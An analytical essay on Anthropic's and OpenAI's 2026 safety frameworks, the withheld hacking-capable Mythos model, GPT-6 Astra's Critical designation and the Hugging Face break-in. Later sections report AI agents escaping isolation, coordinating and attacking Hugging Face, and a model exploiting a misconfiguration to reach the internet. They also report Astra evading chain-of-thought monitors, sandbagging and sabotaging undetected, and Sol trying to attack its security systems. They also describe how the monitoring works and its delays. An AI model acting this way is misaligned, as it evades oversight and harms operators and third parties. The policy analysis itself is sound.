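The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices, and that those practices are "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, as its own chief executive admits. If he is right, falling a few months behind would matter much less than Anthropic assumes in version 3.

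The old promise may also never have been binding. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changing the policy still takes effort. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

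The promise seems to have worked when it was fairly easy to keep. It helped get the ASL-3 safeguards built, and Anthropic applied them to a model that might not have needed them. When the company expected that keeping the promise could mean stopping for years, it changed the promise. The change brought criticism and some loss of trust, which was evidently not enough to prevent it. A stronger commitment would need someone outside the company who could refuse a change, or at least delay it until after the decision it would affect.

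Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Those promises were already weak. Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 count set no conditions for halting deployment, and outside assessors had found such documents too vague for readers to predict what a company would do.

Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would unilaterally slow down much because of such a policy, so he saw little to lose in saying so. His prediction is plausible, but employees and journalists can hold a company to a written promise even if its managers would rather ignore it.

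### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had chosen to delay its next model. Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

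Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had happened. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number still gives some support to Karnofsky's worry that the company had neglected ordinary security while it concentrated on protecting model weights.

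Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use, but not for research into making future models more capable.

The delay complicates both sides of the argument about version 3. Anthropic slowed down though no rule forced it to, which suggests that a company's leaders may act on their own judgement. But Karnofsky had been sceptical that any leading developer would slow down significantly by itself. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is still far shorter than the several-year pause that Karnofsky feared the old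 policy might require.

The policy may have played some part in the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, stated on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Amodei, however, presented the delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard.

A voluntary delay is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. It accepts that the company did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day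 of Amodei's essay, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

An ordinary capability threshold would have been of limited use here, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Anthropic could have tested its previous model and forecast how much better the next one would be, but the pressures Karnofsky described could easily have influenced the forecast. The company's own security is easier to check in advance. Anthropic could list the protections it must have before it starts a training run and let an outside auditor confirm that they are in place. If it wrote the standard it applied in November into its policy, outsiders could tell whether it kept to that standard the next time a delay would hurt its business.

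## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld over its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so no rule required this decision. Nearly eight months later, Anthropic made another major safety decision that no rule required when it delayed its next model.

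### What the policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. In the model's system card, Anthropic assessed the model against each of the policy's four thresholds.

| Threshold in version 3.1 | Anthropic's finding on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Hard to say whether the model crosses it; with safeguards, the risk is "very low but not negligible" |
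| Help with novel chemical and biological weapons | Not crossed; the risk would stay low even after a general release |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Applies to this model; the risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research | Not crossed, though Anthropic was less confident of this than for any earlier model |

None of these findings ruled out a general release. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and wrote in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

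The assessment covered hacking only indirectly. In a separate risk report, Anthropic considered whether the model might tamper with the systems of an organisation that uses it, which strong hacking skills could make more damaging. No threshold covered the different threat of a criminal using the model to break into a hospital's systems.

The older policy would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model either, since it only kept hacking under review. Version 3.0 dropped that review, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic did not explain why. They suggested the company may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

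Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk makes that plausible. Its policy uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could be terrible without meeting that definition. Anthropic uses a lower threshold in the separate framework it wrote to comply with regulations, close to the Californian definition that xAI adopted.

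Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the last mention of hacking, took effect on 24 February. That same day, the company gave its staff access to the first early version of Mythos Preview, the model that would make hacking an urgent concern.

### How Anthropic reached the decision

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems.

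Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on nearly all the usual hacking tests, so they were of little help. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and the model solved every one in all ten trials. The company paid more attention to what the model could do with real software.

In one test, Anthropic gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts during earlier work. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models when the testers took those two away.

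Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic counted thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

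Anthropic wrote that "we decided" on a restricted release because of these findings, but it did not say who made the decision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment plans after reviewing the risk assessment, so they presumably made this one too. Anthropic was allowed to hold the model back but not required to, so releasing it to everyone would also have complied with the company's thresholds.

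### The restricted programme for defenders

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

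The partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors three kinds of activity:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing a computer worm, which is hardly ever innocent.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits (working methods of attack), which defenders sometimes need to do.
- **Dual use**, such as looking for flaws, which is usually legitimate.

It chose not to block any of these for the partners, because filters would hinder defensive work. Protection therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly.

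In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. This seriously limits the value of a head start, because a flaw that has been found but not fixed can still be exploited with the next capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

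### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided independent evidence on the model's hacking ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports directing the model to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

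Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site.

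In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Glasswing partners had received this newer version on 7 April. AISI's first results had therefore understated the hacking ability of the model that the partners were already using.

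Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Some of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests that much of it was real. If Anthropic had set a threshold at a 50% success rate on The Last Ones, neither result would have shown whether the model had crossed it.

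### Doubts about the danger

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was "right about on trend" for a model of its size and computing power, but he did not conclude that the model was harmless. He pointed out that the Glasswing partners took the danger seriously, as did the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who called an urgent meeting of bank leaders.

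Other sceptics compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on several hacking tests and had launched without disaster. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI explains that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ball, who compared Mythos with what one would expect from its size and computing power, whereas Epoch AI compared it with the trend over time. An unusually large model can perform as expected for its size and still be ahead of that trend.

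The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they already know about. Epoch AI saw less evidence of a leap in the ability to find new ones. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. The security company AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

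Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access to the model would probably have led to many more successful attacks unless everyone patched software much faster. That supports a restricted release, even if Anthropic's most dramatic examples made the model's abilities seem newer than they were.

Ball notes that people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. Google and OpenAI already had thresholds for it. If he is right, his remark counts more against Anthropic's policy than against its decision, because the policy's writers could have prepared for a danger that arrived as forecast.

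### The general release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and at first only a few trusted partners could use it.

The case for a general release rested on the new safeguards, because the model had not become less dangerous and defenders had not finished their work. On a test in which models must carry out an entire attack, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%, according to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch AI. Anthropic had described the backlog of unpatched flaws less than three weeks earlier.

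Anthropic had outlined those safeguards in April. It planned to test them first on a less capable Opus model, then use them in widely available models to block prohibited requests and most high-risk dual-use requests. This plan fits Epoch AI's evidence fairly well, because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in developing exploits, which Anthropic counted as high-risk dual use. Its advantage in finding flaws was less certain, and defenders have more reason to want help finding flaws than developing exploits.

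But Anthropic did not say in April how well the safeguards had to work before it would release such a model. An outsider judging them would want to know how often a determined attacker gets past the filters and how often the filters block a legitimate user. Without a stated condition for release, even good figures for both could not show that the model had met it.

Anthropic has since made restricted access permanent. On 6 October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

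### How a list of thresholds goes out of date

The Mythos decision can be used as evidence for or against rules based on evaluations. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reader objected to treating the footnote as proof that the policy had failed to control the release. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have found a specific danger of a kind the policy wasn't meant to address. On this view, the company used its judgement in a case the policy didn't cover, as any sensible company would.

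Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision from the policy, or could show that it was wrong, because the policy had no wording on hacking comparable to its rule on disclosing risks. Outsiders can at least argue about that rule, which required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to do so on time. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April, but said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether it broke the rule depends on whether access for selected partners counts as public deployment.

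Part of the problem is how fast models' hacking ability grows. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, the time Anthropic took to produce version 3.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. A danger that seems too small to include when a company starts drafting its rules may be urgent by the time the board approves them.

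The obvious fix is to add a threshold after each surprise, but Anthropic was slow to add one for hacking. It adopted two new versions of its policy in the seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, and none of the changes it listed for them concerned hacking. A new threshold would also need new tests, because most of the existing ones were already too easy for the model.

A company could instead commit to explaining any restriction it places on a model because of a danger missing from its list. It would have to publish the evidence, name the person who decided and state what would justify lifting the restriction. Outsiders could then check the next decision against those conditions, though they still couldn't predict the first. Ball proposes a network of private organisations to verify developers' claims about their safeguards. Such organisations could have tested Fable 5's filters before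 its release, and if the company had published a condition in April, they would have had a standard to test against.

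## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability

OpenAI already had a written threshold for hacking ability when its model Astra crossed it in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had no such threshold when it faced a similar decision about Mythos Preview four months earlier. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, added safeguards and began releasing the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The rule clearly required the company to act, but was much less clear about how much action would be enough.

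### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI applied the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to Astra. This version covers three kinds of ability, called tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability if it creates a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable and new compared with what existing tools already allow. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

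Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack significantly more likely or more damaging. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat that has no precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses laboratory tools to make a biological threat without human help |
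| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than people, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

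A model meets the first condition for Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human involvement, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security while developing it and adequate safeguards before releasing it. For hacking ability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. At the Critical threshold, it needs safeguards throughout development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

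OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. It can follow these with slower investigations by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, judges all the evidence together and recommends what to do, so no score is decisive by itself.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Unless the board steps in, the person with the final say on safety is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

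### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It did so as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. It had started preparing in June, when it announced that its models were approaching the threshold.

OpenAI also prepared early for hacking. Before any model reached High, it planned and tested as though each new one might. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Less than seven months later, it designated Astra Critical.

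The first warning about Astra came from tests in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

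The framework covers this stage only partly. It calls for extra safeguards both on models that have reached Critical and on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The instruction to halt development appears beside the threshold, so it is less clear whether OpenAI should halt development of a model that might have crossed it.

### The evidence behind the designation

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to make the designation, which it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

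On the newer flaws, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less text. Astra also found and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a browser attack that, when someone opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

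These results are narrower than the definition of Critical, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. OpenAI's post did not explain how many systems count as many, or how much the experts guided the model. Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the test used. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on another hacking test, ExploitGym. A rule that blocked models scoring 50% or more on that test would not have blocked Astra.

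OpenAI therefore relied on its overall judgement, as the framework allows, and leaned towards caution. That seems right for a model that had just broken into a modern browser and an operating system. But an outsider who saw the same scores could not have predicted the decision from the framework.

### The work that OpenAI paused

On 7 August, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold and that it was moving safety research into the new environments first.

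OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Not all of this was because of the threshold. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI might well have paused even without a Preparedness Framework.

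The company now also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If it looks like a serious breach, staff should stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

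A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected it, a long time for a model working at machine speed. OpenAI has since shortened the last step and can now halt a research task within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. People still need time to decide to give the order.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which a company would be unlikely to accept just to look careful.

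### Safeguards for the public release

OpenAI designed the release safeguards to protect against criminals using Astra to attack people and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably so that criminals would find it harder to misuse. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

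Real attackers may do better or worse than this. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for the test, and in the released product it adds classifiers that block harmful requests even when the model would answer them. It also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI relied on better training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and left open a shortcut: attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action by Astra, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

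On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A model may, for example, behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI also clarified how the shortcut test related to Astra's training, which matters because a model can learn to pass one test without becoming safer in general.

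The monitoring also had a weakness. It depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol could, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

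OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gave this finding the same prominence as the improvements. It stressed that Astra had evaded the monitors when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, one of the main safeguards for Critical models became less dependable in the first model that needed it.

The finding also matters for later evaluations because it is harder to show that a model is below a threshold if it can hide its ability. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome such behaviour or assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests.

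### Who gets the full hacking abilities

The public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but blocks requests to create exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for security work.

This resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning to the start of the release, compared with Anthropic's nine weeks.

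Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the interface for software developers stops.

### What the threshold changed

The framework required OpenAI to respond, but the company made most of the important choices at the time.

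| Subject | What the framework required | What OpenAI decided in August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and adequate safeguards throughout | To pause work that fell short of new security requirements and continue the rest |
| Monitoring | No particular system | To monitor all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company |
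| Misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Which safeguards to use, and that they were good enough |
| Access | No particular limit, though it lists trusted access as one possible safeguard | To begin with a small group of testers and expand later |
| Publicity | An account of the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning at a major release | To announce the first warning four weeks before the release |

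OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards before it needed one. Its April 2025 framework contains a detailed list of security controls for High models and examples of other safeguards, but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it designated Astra on 1 September.

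This gap made the instruction to halt much weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had to stop only until it had written a standard. It announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning, so it could argue that it had met the condition at once. It could also argue that the halt did not apply until 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and by then it considered the safeguards sufficient.

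Neither argument is unreasonable, and OpenAI never announced a complete halt to work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was slowing development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework. That may be a sensible response, but most readers would not take "halt" to mean slowing down.

The warning also came late for a rule meant to provide protection during development. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it found the model might be Critical, and some of that use did not meet the security requirements OpenAI then introduced. The framework lets the company test a model partway through training if it expects trouble. Since Sol had already reached High, testing Astra earlier might have given the company more time.

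### The planned rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of the company's main safety document. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Only three months earlier, when it published a companion document for legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

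OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by the start of December. The closest substitute is *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an 18 November post that describes the company's current practice. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

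Reviews between stages could fix one of the problems in the Astra case, because OpenAI would have to check a model before its own staff used it widely. But the post's wording is weaker than the framework's. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards in every release it covers. This may be loose wording in a public summary, but if it describes a real change, the group has lost some of its authority.

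At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. As People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

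Perplexity measures general ability and does not depend on a list of dangers, so it might have detected the hacking ability that Anthropic's thresholds missed. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays his remarks, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures and that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced.

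The proposed condition for the first threshold is that people can still monitor the model. Astra would be an awkward test of this condition, because OpenAI released the model despite finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

A rule also needs people to apply it, and accounts conflict about who was doing so at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work on assessing catastrophic risks among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

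*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes both accounts and notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two sides seem to agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about whether a team still exists. Specialists in existing teams may understand the technical details better, and Jain could give the overall view.

That overall view matters because the tracked categories affect each other. According to the framework, a model able to hack its way past monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. There is no public evidence that the reorganisation harmed the assessment of Astra, which reached a cautious conclusion about a week after the reported change.

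### Whether the rule worked or gave way

There is a fairly strong case that the rule worked. OpenAI had named the danger years in advance, tested for it, announced an unwelcome result and spent time and computing power on safeguards before releasing the model. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also did not use its exception for less careful competitors to justify the release.

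The pressure that Karnofsky described also did not keep OpenAI from concluding that its model had crossed the threshold. But he was writing about thresholds that could stop a company for years. At OpenAI, crossing the threshold led to a delay of weeks, and the company could decide for itself when to end it, so staff had less reason to distort the result.

Critics can point to earlier loosening of OpenAI's rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework removed the low and medium levels and allowed the release of models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus with stronger requirements for safeguards.

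The change is smaller than it looks. OpenAI used to rerun its tests on models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could have passed under the old rule too. OpenAI abandoned that method as flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately, which should help it learn more about how a safeguard might fail.

OpenAI did not rewrite the rule to allow Astra's release, since the wording stayed the same from the first warning onward. The more serious criticism is that the rule lacked its most important part, a description of the safeguards a Critical model needed. Within four weeks, OpenAI decided what those safeguards should be, built them, tested them and judged them sufficient.

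OpenAI could close much of this gap with a step its framework already includes. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives Astra's 91.5% refusal rate but not the rate OpenAI had required. If OpenAI published the required scores before testing its next Critical model, outsiders could see whether the model had met the standard or the company had lowered it.

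## The Hugging Face break-in and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Most deployment rules take effect when a company is about to release a model. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, when no release was due. In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. OpenAI's capability thresholds neither prevented the break-in nor required the company to shelve the model.

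### A test that turned into an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

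OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied several private code repositories. METR, which investigated the incident, gave much the same figures in August. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

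To find out how well a model can hack, testers give it tools, weaken its refusals and set it hard problems, all of which make the test more dangerous. A gentler test would have been safer, but OpenAI would have learned less from it. Testers don't know how capable the model is until they have run the test, so they need to contain it as if it might do much better than they expect.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only partly addressed this. Its full requirement for safeguards throughout development began at the Critical level, which no OpenAI model had reached by July. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal programming agents and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

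Internal use had also caused trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the model's persistence helped it with mathematics but also gave it more opportunities to do things its users didn't want.

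OpenAI used those failures to build new tests before restoring limited access. Internal deployment is therefore hazardous, but it also gives a company evidence it can't easily get elsewhere. If a rule banned internal deployment, customers would be left to discover the same failures.

Stronger isolation reduced the danger but did not remove it. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common industry standards.

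### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

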